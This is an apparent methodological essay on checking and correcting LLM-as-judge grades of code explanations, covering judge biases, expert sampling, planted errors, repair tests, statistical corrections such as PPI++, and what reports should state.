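Model judges have improved most at telling correct code from wrong code. On CodeJudgeBench, accuracy rose from 59% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to 80% with Claude 4 Sonnet (2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82%. Jiang and colleagues think these gains come mainly from the newer models reasoning at length before they answer. Even small reasoning models beat much larger models trained specifically as judges.

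Order and length bias have also shrunk but not disappeared. In 2026, MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 32% for the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B on the same questions.

Leniency has changed less predictably. The strongest judges in *OSReward* were still more likely to approve failures than to reject successes, while GPT-5.6 Sol erred towards strictness on code migrations. Instability has persisted, and the newer GPT-4.1-mini was less stable at temperature 0 than GPT-4o-mini. The evidence on comments in code is older, since Moon and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and early 2025. Later models may well resist being swayed by a comment such as "correct code", but checking this takes only a few minutes.

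| Fault | Sign in one's own data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Nearly everything passes, including empty diagnoses and ones copied from other problems | Expert reference; separate questions on cause and remedy; a veto for any judge that rejects |
| Fallacy oversight | False diagnoses pass when a working repair follows them | Hide the generator's own repair |
| Comments, labels and tone | Verdicts change after someone adds praise or a source | Delete comments, names and self-praise |
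| Order | Verdicts change when two explanations trade places | Use both orders and count changed verdicts as ties, or grade one at a time |
| Length | Longer explanations get better grades than shorter ones that an expert rated equally | Same word limit for every generator; stronger judge |
| Missed small changes | Justifications would fit the opposite claim equally well | Make the recommended edit and run the tests |
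| Changing verdicts | A second run gives different grades | Temperature 0; majority of three runs; an expert for the toss-ups |

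## Checking a judge with few experts or none

Researchers who use a model judge because they can't find enough experts still need experts to check it, but checking takes far fewer labels than grading every explanation. One Perl programmer could label about 100 explanations in two or three days. Without even that much help, researchers can plant known errors, run code, or compare several judges with one another, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

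### A small sample graded by experts

If a judge has rejected 60 of 600 explanations and approved the rest, a random sample of 100 would contain only about ten rejected explanations, too few to tell whether the rejections are sound. Sampling the two groups separately is better, for example by drawing 70 approved explanations and 30 rejected ones at random.

In this invented example, the expert finds that 7 of the 70 approved explanations and 24 of the 30 rejected ones are bad. Rejected explanations are overrepresented in the sample, so the researcher has to scale the counts from each group up to that group's real size.

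| Judge's verdict | Explanations | Labelled by the expert | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad in all | Estimated good in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 70 | 7 | 54 | 486 |
| Rejected | 60 | 30 | 24 | 48 | 12 |

The judge therefore caught an estimated 48 of 102 bad explanations, a specificity of 47%. Its sensitivity is 486 out of 498, or 98%. Without the scaling, its specificity would be 24 out of 31, or 77%, which would make a poor judge look decent.

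Oversampling rejected explanations too heavily leaves too few labels for the approved ones, where all the mistaken approvals are. Finding 7 bad explanations among 70 approved ones is consistent with a true rate of 5% to 19%, and that uncertainty alone puts the specificity between about 32% and 64%. If the main worry is that the judge is too lenient, most of the labels should still go to approved explanations. The same labels can later help correct the judge's scores.

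The sample should cover many programs, since ten explanations of one bug largely repeat the same test. It should also leave out any explanation the researcher used while adjusting the judge's prompt.

#### Labels before verdicts

An expert who sees the judge's verdict first is likely to go along with it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. The essay adds that time pressure makes this worse, and that feeding the resulting labels back to the judge as examples contaminates the signal meant to correct it.

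People grading without help find it hard to sum up a long answer in one grade, and they refine their criteria as they go, so an expert's fiftieth label may follow a different standard from the first. A practice batch of about 20 explanations lets the experts settle what the criteria mean before they start on the real sample. Asking separate questions about the cause, the remedy and any false statements makes each decision easier.

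Once the expert's labels are recorded, the expert can read the judge's reasons wherever the two disagree. The judge will sometimes be right, and the expert can then revise the label. The researcher should keep both the original and the revised labels, because revisions limited to disagreements can only move the labels towards the judge's.

#### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge agrees with experts closely enough, which an agreement figure alone doesn't establish. A judge passes if it represents a group of experts about as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

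1. Set one expert aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining experts gave the same grade as the judge, and what share gave the same grade as the expert set aside.
2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as that expert did, and ρ_expert, the share on which the expert did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_expert − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. If d is ρ_expert − ρ_judge, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items, the test statistic is t = (d − ε)/(s/√n). A clearly negative value favours the judge.
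4. Do the same for every other expert, and correct the results for running several tests.
5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. The exception, a set of chat comparisons from the study by Zheng and colleagues, had only 120 items with about two labels each, so the test had little power to pass any model.

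When nearly all the explanations are good, the test can pass a judge that approves every one without reading it. Suppose that three experts agree on every label, with 90 explanations good and 10 bad. The judge ties with each expert on the 90 good explanations and loses on the 10 bad ones, so ρ_judge is 0.9, ρ_expert is 1 and d is 0.1, which is within the allowance of 0.2. The value of t is about −3.3, and the judge beats all three experts.

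Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest weighting each item by how rare its majority grade is. Each bad explanation then counts nine times as much as a good one, d rises to 0.5, and the judge fails. Weighting also makes the result less precise. By their formula, the 100 weighted items give only about as much precision as 36 unweighted ones.

A researcher with only one Perl expert can use a variation of the test that checks whether the judge matches the expert more often than several non-experts do. Passing shows that the judge is a better substitute for the expert than the available non-experts. That may not be hard, given that the Python programmers tested by Kaufman and Murali caught only half of the incorrect assertions.

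The original test also requires the same experts to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, a judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

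Both tests use the experts' shared opinion as the standard, which suits questions that only people can answer. When a compiler can check a claim about Swift, the researcher should compare the judge's verdict with the compiler's result.

### Planting known errors

A researcher without expert labels can still create explanations whose correct grade is known, by inserting a mistake into a sound one. *MAWILE* (2026) cites an early example from 2024, in which Doddapaneni and colleagues added known faults to answers to see whether judges detected them.

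The starting point should be an explanation that an expert has approved, or one whose advice makes the program pass when someone follows it exactly. The researcher then writes one version with a false claim and another in which only the wording changes. For the `digits` function, which should return 0 when a number has no odd digits, the set might look like this:

| Version | Explanation | Correct grade |
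|---|---|---|
| Original | "`product` stays at 1 when every digit is even. Return 0 in that case." | Good |
| Reworded | "If no digit is odd, `product` never changes from 1. The function should then return 0." | Good |
| False cause | "`product` stays at 1 when any digit is even. Return 0 if there are no odd digits." | Bad |
| False remedy | "`product` stays at 1 when every digit is even. Return −1 in that case." | Bad |

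The reworded version is necessary because a judge that rejected every altered text would catch every planted error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges with both kinds of edit on scientific claims, after human annotators had decided which edits changed the meaning. When set to be about equally steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. All seven were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more certain. It would therefore make sense to plant some errors of certainty in explanations of code, such as changing "can overflow" to "always overflows".

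Models can write the versions too, although someone should check them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote 493 pairs of replies, one meeting a criterion and one violating it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in the right direction on 37.7% of pairs, changed it in the wrong direction on 17.8%, and gave both replies the same verdict on the rest. This result from a small judge is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, but counting the changes in the wrong direction is a good idea with any judge.

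Simple scripts can also make some of the edits used to test a judge. The edits in *BabelJudge* (2026) include dropping sentences, changing numbers and removing names, none of which requires knowing the language of the text. In an explanation of code, changing a line number or index produces a false claim that the judge should catch. Dropping a sentence may leave the explanation true but incomplete, so its correct grade depends on the grading criteria.

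*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) plants the error earlier, in the material the generator reads. If the generator repeats the false value in its answer, the judges grade that answer against the original material. A researcher could do the same with an altered compiler message or page of documentation. The false claim would then be in the generator's own words and fit the rest of the explanation, so it should be harder to spot than a single changed word.

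The number of planted errors needed depends on how precisely the judge's catch rate must be known. A judge that catches 16 of 20 has a true catch rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, while one that catches 80 of 100 has a rate between 71% and 87%. Fewer errors are enough to expose a complete blind spot. A judge that could catch even half of the errors of one kind would miss ten out of ten only about once in a thousand tries. So a reasonable set might have 100 errors per programming language, with at least ten of each kind and as many harmless rewordings.

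A judge that catches planted errors may still miss real ones. GPT-4-turbo caught most planted bugs but only half of the wrong Java functions that models had written. The catch rate on planted errors therefore can't be used as the judge's specificity in later calculations. People also plant only the errors they can think of, and someone who doesn't know Swift wouldn't think to plant advice to use a `var` parameter.

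### Running code to test an explanation

Tests can check some explanations without a judge or an expert. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) used them to grade introductory Python students' plain-English descriptions of short functions. GPT-4 wrote a function from only the student's description. If that function passed the tests for the original, the description counted as correct.

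Trained teaching assistants had marked 6,380 answers to 42 exam questions. The results agreed with their marks at a kappa of 0.58, which hardly changed when GPT-4 wrote five functions and the majority decided the grade.

Most of the disagreements were answers that the tests passed and the assistants failed. The assistants required a description of the function's purpose, so they failed "the sum of the elements in the list divided by the length" as a description of a function that returns an average. That answer is true, so for a researcher who cares only about truth, the tests were right to pass it, and 0.58 probably understates how well the method works. Kappa was above 0.8 on some questions with longer code, which students could not easily go through line by line.

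The method also failed some good answers. Students wrote that a function returns the text "between y and z", meaning the variables, but GPT-4 searched for the letters y and z. Giving GPT-4 the names of the function's inputs would probably fix this.

#### A repair test with three arms

An explanation of a bug needs a different test, because whoever follows the advice has to see the broken program, and a model that sees it may find the bug without the explanation. Conversely, Wong and colleagues found that rationales rated as good often led to failing code because the student model couldn't carry out the advice. The pass rate therefore depends on the model that repairs the program as well as on the explanation.

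Giving the same fixer each program three times can separate the two:

- with the explanation
- with no explanation
- with a corrupted copy of the explanation, about as long as the real one but with a false cause and a false remedy

The figures below are invented. They show the share of 200 broken Perl programs that each of three fixers might repair, with one attempt in each arm.

| Fixer | With the explanation | With none | With a corrupted copy |
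|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| Middling | 64% | 30% | 18% |
| Strong | 96% | 95% | 94% |

The weak fixer isn't good enough at Perl to use good advice, so its 12% pass rate doesn't show that the explanations are bad. Nor is the strong fixer's 96% evidence that they are good, because that model doesn't need the advice and doesn't follow it when it is false. Only the middling fixer gives a useful result. The explanations raise its pass rate by 34 points and the corrupted copies lower it by 12, so it must be using their content. If the corrupted copies had helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would have come from something else, such as a longer prompt.

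To check a judge, the researcher divides the middling fixer's results by the judge's verdict on each explanation.

| Judge's verdict | Programs | With the explanation | With none | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 160 | 72% | 30% | 42 points |
| Bad | 40 | 32% | 30% | 2 points |

If the judge graded at random, the gain would be about 34 points in both rows. The gains differ by 40 points, with a margin of error of about ±23 points, so the judge's verdicts are better than random. Subtracting the pass rate without an explanation also answers much of the objection that easy bugs are easier both to explain and to fix.

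A suitable fixer might repair between 20% and 50% of the programs without an explanation. Because the leading models of late 2026 are so capable, staying in that range means choosing a smaller model or harder programs. The fixer should come from a different model family than the generator and the judge. The researcher should also remove any finished code from the explanations, because otherwise the fixer will copy it.

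Even a well-designed repair test measures only whether an explanation is useful. An explanation of `digits` that made a false claim about the loop but then gave working advice would still score very well. Planted errors are a better test of whether a judge notices such false claims.

### Agreement among models

The easiest check is to see whether several judges give the same grades. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues made an early case for this in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024). They compared models with human raters on ten tasks, including the code summaries that Haque and colleagues had paid programmers to rate. The more the three best models agreed with one another on a task, the more they tended to agree with people (rank correlation 0.65).

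Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model can replace one human rater per item if the models' agreement with each other (alpha) is above 0.5. If agreement is lower, they suggest using the model only for items on which it is confident. They advise against replacing more than one rater per item, because models agree with each other so much that this would inflate the overall agreement.

The correlation comes from ten tasks in only five datasets, so it is a rough guide. Later evidence is less favourable. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models and three people grade 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows some results from both studies. The figures from Ahmed and colleagues are alphas, and those from Mukherjee and colleagues are ordinary correlations.

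| Study | What the raters judged | Two people | Model and person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Whether two functions have the same goal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Whether a code summary is accurate | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Whether a code summary is concise | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Whether a code change resolves a warning | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
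| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether an answer meets checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether an answer contains invented claims | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Low agreement among models is a sign that their judgments may not be reliable. When rating code changes that might resolve a warning, the two people agreed closely, while the models agreed with neither the people nor each other. High agreement among models is much less informative. The models agreed with each other almost equally on whether summaries were accurate and whether they were concise, but their agreement with people was more than twice as high on accuracy.

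The results on invented claims matter most for explanations of code. On those claims, the models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 66% of that level. On the checkable requirements it was 88%, which fits the earlier evidence that judges do better on narrow questions with a definite answer.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding judges to a panel did not close the gap. The panel's average moved towards the models' consensus rather than the human one, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from judge to judge.

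A judge that consistently repeats its verdicts can mislead in the same way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

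A judge's good result on a public benchmark may not carry over to diagnoses of Perl, which is a reason not to rely on somebody else's check. Norman and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on the chat questions from Zheng and colleagues, but twentieth on a set that tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer.

### Checks that need no labels

Several proposals from 2026 try to check a judge using its own records. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for screening judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The procedure looks for missing or constant scores, compares small judges with larger ones, tests whether judges favor models from their own family, and checks whether the choice between two coaches depends on which judge is used.

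The procedure did find faults. Some of the coaches' replies ran on into repeated or invented text until they reached the length limit. Four of the five judges gave these replies much lower marks for relevance. Even without dental expertise, a researcher can see that something is wrong with the fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, which gave them 0.98 on average, compared with 0.99 for the other replies.

No dental expert graded any of the replies, and DeShong and colleagues say that their screening only narrows the set of candidates. The last stage, in which experts would grade the replies without seeing the judges' scores, is still a proposal.

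In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) examined a judge made of three cooperating agents. One forms an opinion of a program, another turns that opinion into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims. The judge picks the program with more claims that pass the check. Using only the logs, the researchers found that on 76.6% of comparisons the system asked the same questions about the correct program and the faulty one, so the answers could not separate them.

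When the researchers withheld the system's verdicts in cases where the logs showed no basis for one, accuracy rose from 20.7% on all comparisons to 36.9% on the remaining half, so even verdicts with a sensible basis were often wrong. The same model was right 73.4% of the time when asked directly which program was correct.

Another method that needs no human labels is to have a model summarise a program several times and treat consistent summaries as a sign that it understands the code. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, found that this consistency only partly matched how well people understood the same code. A model's summaries can agree with each other and still be wrong. Having a stronger model check the summaries helped, but whether the stronger model is right is still in question.

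These checks can rule out a judge that is unstable, unresponsive or biased, but they can't show that its verdicts are correct. They can also help decide which explanations an expert with only a few hours should label. Explanations on which two judges disagree are good candidates, because at least one judge must be wrong about each. The expert should also label a random sample of those on which the judges agree, because mistakes the judges share appear only there.

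## Correcting the scores and reporting them

A judge's pass rate is the share of explanations that it approves, which usually differs from the share that are good. If a researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a short calculation turns the first figure into an estimate of the second. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges. If p is the pass rate and θ is the true share of good explanations, then:

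1. p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)
2. p + specificity − 1 = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
3. θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first line adds up the good and the bad explanations that the judge approves. The other two lines solve for θ.

In the earlier example, the expert approved 90 of 100 explanations and the judge approved 92. The judge's sensitivity was 86/90 (0.956) and its specificity was 4/10 (0.40). Suppose those 100 were drawn at random from 600, and the judge approved 440 of the other 500, or 88%. The formula gives a corrected pass rate of 0.28/0.356, or about 79%, for those 500. This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than about 93% of the explanations are good, and too low when more are.

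A researcher who sampled approved and rejected explanations separately, then scaled up the counts, already has a corrected rate and doesn't need the formula. The formula is most useful when the share of bad explanations differs between the labelled set and the set being graded, because all it needs from the labelled set is how often the judge approves good explanations and how often it approves bad ones.

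### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The estimate of 79% depends on a specificity measured on ten bad explanations. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

where n is the number of explanations that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good explanations that the expert labelled. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (the square root of this variance) either side of the estimate.

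For small samples, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds one imaginary success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, makes a similar adjustment to the pass rate, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. The interval in the example then runs from 59% to 98%. Over half of the variance comes from the specificity, and dividing by the small denominator nearly triples the standard error.

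The paper also includes a rule for dividing the labels between good and bad explanations after a pilot of about ten of each. Here the rule gives roughly 30 bad and 70 good, but that split would only reduce the margin from about ±20 points to ±18.

The expert's labels alone give a better estimate than the corrected score. The expert approved 90 of 100 randomly chosen explanations, so the true share of good explanations is about 90%, give or take about 6 points. Even if the judge could grade unlimited explanations, and its sensitivity and specificity were equal, the corrected score would beat the expert's labels only if both rates were above 85%. That threshold applies to the easiest case, where half the explanations are good. If 91% are good, both rates must be above about 93%. The paper tested seven judges on human votes between chatbots, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini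 was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### What the 91.1% in the repair study could mean

In the repair study, GPT-4 called 91.1% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's rationales for Perl, Go and Swift good. Wong and colleagues measured neither of GPT-4's error rates, so the formula can only show what the 91.1% would mean under different assumptions. With perfect sensitivity, it reduces to 1 − 0.089/specificity:

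| Specificity | True share of good rationales |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

Perfect sensitivity is the least favourable assumption for Wong and colleagues, because if GPT-4 also rejected some good rationales, the true share of good rationales would be higher at each specificity.

Borrowing error rates from another study can produce impossible results. GPT-4-turbo approved 72% of correct Java functions and rejected 50% of wrong ones, and with those rates the formula gives 0.411/0.22, or 187%. Its rates for Python functions give 510%. The pass rate of a judge that does better than chance must lie between 1 − specificity and sensitivity. GPT-4 approved 91.1% of the rationales, which is above the 72% sensitivity measured on Java functions, so its sensitivity on the rationales must have been at least 91%.

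Rates borrowed from another study are more likely to mislead when the corrected score looks reasonable. In the study of feedback on Dart programs, the published figures imply that GPT-4 had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.50 when judging whether feedback mentioned every fault. Applying those rates to the repair study's 91.1% gives a plausible 89%. But GPT-4 had a model solution for the Dart programs and none for the repair study, so its specificity on the rationales could easily have been lower.

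### Is the link between rationale and code weak?

Wong and colleagues report a weak correlation between good rationales and working code, especially in low-resource languages, but it could not have been strong. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables can reach 1 only if both are "yes" equally often. In the rationale-only results for those languages, GPT-4 rated 91.1% of rationales good, while 10.0% of repairs passed. Even if every passing repair had followed a good rationale, the correlation would have been only 0.10.

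| Languages and arm | Correlation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource, rationale only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Low-resource, rationale plus code | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High-resource, rationale only | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| High-resource, rationale plus code | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The maximum possible correlation in every row is below what most readers would call strong. Measured as a share of that maximum, the correlation isn't consistently weaker for low-resource languages. It is lower for them than for the other languages in the rationale-only arm (44% against 53%) but higher in the other arm (54% against 36%).

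Random errors by the judge would weaken the correlation further. Suppose that GPT-4 had perfect sensitivity and that its false approvals had nothing to do with whether the repair passed. All of the rejected rationales would then be truly bad, and about 5.6% of them led to passing code. If the bad rationales that GPT-4 approved had the same pass rate, the rest of the passing repairs must have followed good rationales:

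| Specificity | Pass rate after a truly good rationale | True correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.42 |

The link could therefore be moderately strong if GPT-4 had approved nearly everything. If its errors were related to how difficult the bug was, the true correlation could be higher or lower than these figures.

The claim that a good rationale is often not enough holds under all but the most extreme assumptions. Only 10.0% of repairs passed, and this figure comes from tests rather than GPT-4's judgments. If more than 20% of the rationales were good, most of the good ones must therefore have been followed by failing code. For the share of good rationales to exceed 20%, GPT-4's specificity needs to be only about 0.11.

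Wong and colleagues think the student models don't know the rarer languages well enough, and they also have evidence for this that doesn't depend on a judge. They counted syntax errors after the last round of repair. In the low-resource languages, the average fell from 30.9 with rationales alone to 16.9 after training on rationales and code. In the common languages, it fell only from 20.2 to 15.3. A model that follows good advice but writes invalid Swift would produce this pattern.

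### Combining the judge with expert labels

The correction formula uses the expert's labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labeled explanations are a random sample, the labels also give a direct estimate of the share of good explanations, which the formula doesn't use. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels for both purposes. It starts from the judge's pass rate on the explanations that the expert didn't grade, then adds the difference between the expert's and the judge's pass rates on those that both graded. In the example, that is 88 + (90 − 92), or 86%.

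This estimate is right on average as long as the expert graded a random sample of the same explanations, even if the judge is poor. But a poor judge adds noise. A later version, called PPI++, therefore gives the judge's information a weight λ:

estimate = expert's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample).

The best λ is the covariance between the judge's and the expert's grades, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's grades, where n is the number of labelled explanations and N is the number of unlabelled ones. If the judge's grades are unrelated to the expert's, λ is zero. In the example λ is about 0.36, so the estimate is 90 + 0.36 × (88 − 92), or about 89%.

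| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's 100 labels alone | 90% | ±5.9 points |
| Correction formula | 79% | ±20 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 86% | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 89% | ±5.5 points |

With the best weight, the judge's 500 extra grades improve the estimate about as much as 15 extra expert labels would. That is a small gain from a judge that agrees with the expert 90% of the time, though model grades are cheap.

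#### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to extract more information from the same labels. It looks for the combination of true failure rate and judge error rates that makes all the observed grades most probable. It also restricts each error rate to a plausible range calculated from the expert's labels. By default, this range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true error rate, given the labels and no strong prior belief. For the judge in the example, which caught four of ten bad explanations, the method would restrict the specificity to between about 0.26 and 0.58.

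The restriction makes the estimate steadier but can bias it, since the true rate falls outside a 75% interval fairly often. If a fixed limit is wrong, the bias doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so the method suits small samples best. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is roughly the improvement expected from 10% more expert labels. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. Shen and colleagues did not test explanations of code, and their method handles only two grades.

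### How many expert labels a judge can save

Better statistics can't overcome the limits of a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that adding the judge's grades can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), however many items the judge grades. Here r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. In the example r² is about 0.15, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's grades could never be more useful than about 118 expert labels alone.

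They then proved that r² is at most one half when the judge's raw agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels, which means saving half of them. The proof assumes that:

- each item is either good or bad, and the judge gives one of two grades
- the expert labels a random sample
- the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average
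- the method uses only the grades and not the content of the items.

The condition about agreement compares how often the judge grades correctly with how often the generator succeeds, and a judge that is more capable in general can still have the lower rate. If 91% of rationales are good, the theorem's limit applies to a judge that agrees with an expert 90% of the time, however much better it is at programming. Such a judge misgrades 10% of rationales when only 9% are bad.

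A judge that makes fewer mistakes can save more expert labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the generator, prediction-powered inference can make each expert label worth up to four labels used alone, rather than two. The gain also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that 10 of every 100 explanations are bad and the judge misjudges five of the 100. Each expert label is then worth at most 1.9 labels if all five mistakes are false approvals, and at most 2.7 if all five are false rejections.

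In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain from judges giving a single verdict stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that the judge assigned to an answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, helped somewhat. Splitting the items into groups before sampling can also help, although it rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for the best models.

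The theorem is about estimating an overall rate, so it doesn't rule out using a judge to find explanations that an expert should read, or to grade thousands of items that nobody will label.

### Comparing two generators

Correcting a comparison is riskier than correcting a single score, because the judge may make different errors on each generator's text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong a corrected comparison can be. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

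| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

Correcting the scores with the same error rates for Qwen and Gemma made a wrong result worse, and the interval excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

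The results on mathematics questions were less extreme, and the judge's accuracy didn't clearly differ between the two models. The models' true accuracy was almost equal, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So failing to detect a difference in the judge's error rates is only weak evidence that they are the same.

The comparison between teacher and students in the repair study has the same problem. GPT-4 approved 91.1% of the rationales from the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, for the low-resource languages and 86.6% of the students'. If GPT-4 had perfect sensitivity, and its specificity was 0.4 on the teacher's rationales and 0.6 on the students', both true rates would be about 78%. Nobody knows whether GPT-4's error rates differed that much, but a researcher comparing two generators should have an expert label a sample from each.

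### What a report must state

Poor reporting is common in this field. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 conference papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of these fully reproduced the paper's original results.

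Their guidelines, which 22 researchers wrote together and have since revised, separate what a paper must do from what it should do. A paper that uses a model judge must state:

- the judge's role, exact version and settings, and the dates on which it ran
- every prompt, published in full where confidentiality allows, with examples in the paper
- what the grades are meant to measure, and why the chosen measure of agreement suits it
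- why a model may replace human raters in this study
- the judge's known biases, and how far its grades match those of experts.

Validating a sample of grades against experts is only a "should", as is comparing the judge with an open-weight model. Making the validation optional is hard to reconcile with the last requirement, since a paper can't say much about agreement with experts if no expert graded anything. For judges of code explanations, this validation ought to be compulsory whenever the pass rate supports a main finding.

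Baltes and colleagues also repeat Krippendorff's advice to treat an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. Those thresholds don't replace the two error rates, which the correction needs. Fiedler recommends reporting:

- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many expert labels the correction used, and whether they came from each generator
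- sensitivity and specificity, with intervals
- what sources of uncertainty the interval on the final score covers
- for a comparison, how much the judge's accuracy differs between the generators.

When these figures look bad, Fiedler advises researchers to weaken the claim and not to pick the method with the most favourable estimate.

All of this takes little space. For the invented example, the central paragraph might read:

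> The judge approved 440 of 500 Perl explanations (88%). A Perl programmer graded 100 more, chosen at random from the same set, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and approved 90. The judge approved 86 of those 90 (96% sensitivity) and rejected 4 of the 10 that the programmer rejected (40% specificity; 95% interval 17% to 69%). Combining both sets of grades with PPI++, we estimate that 89% of the explanations are good, give or take 5.5 points. The judge misses too many bad explanations for us to rely on its individual verdicts.
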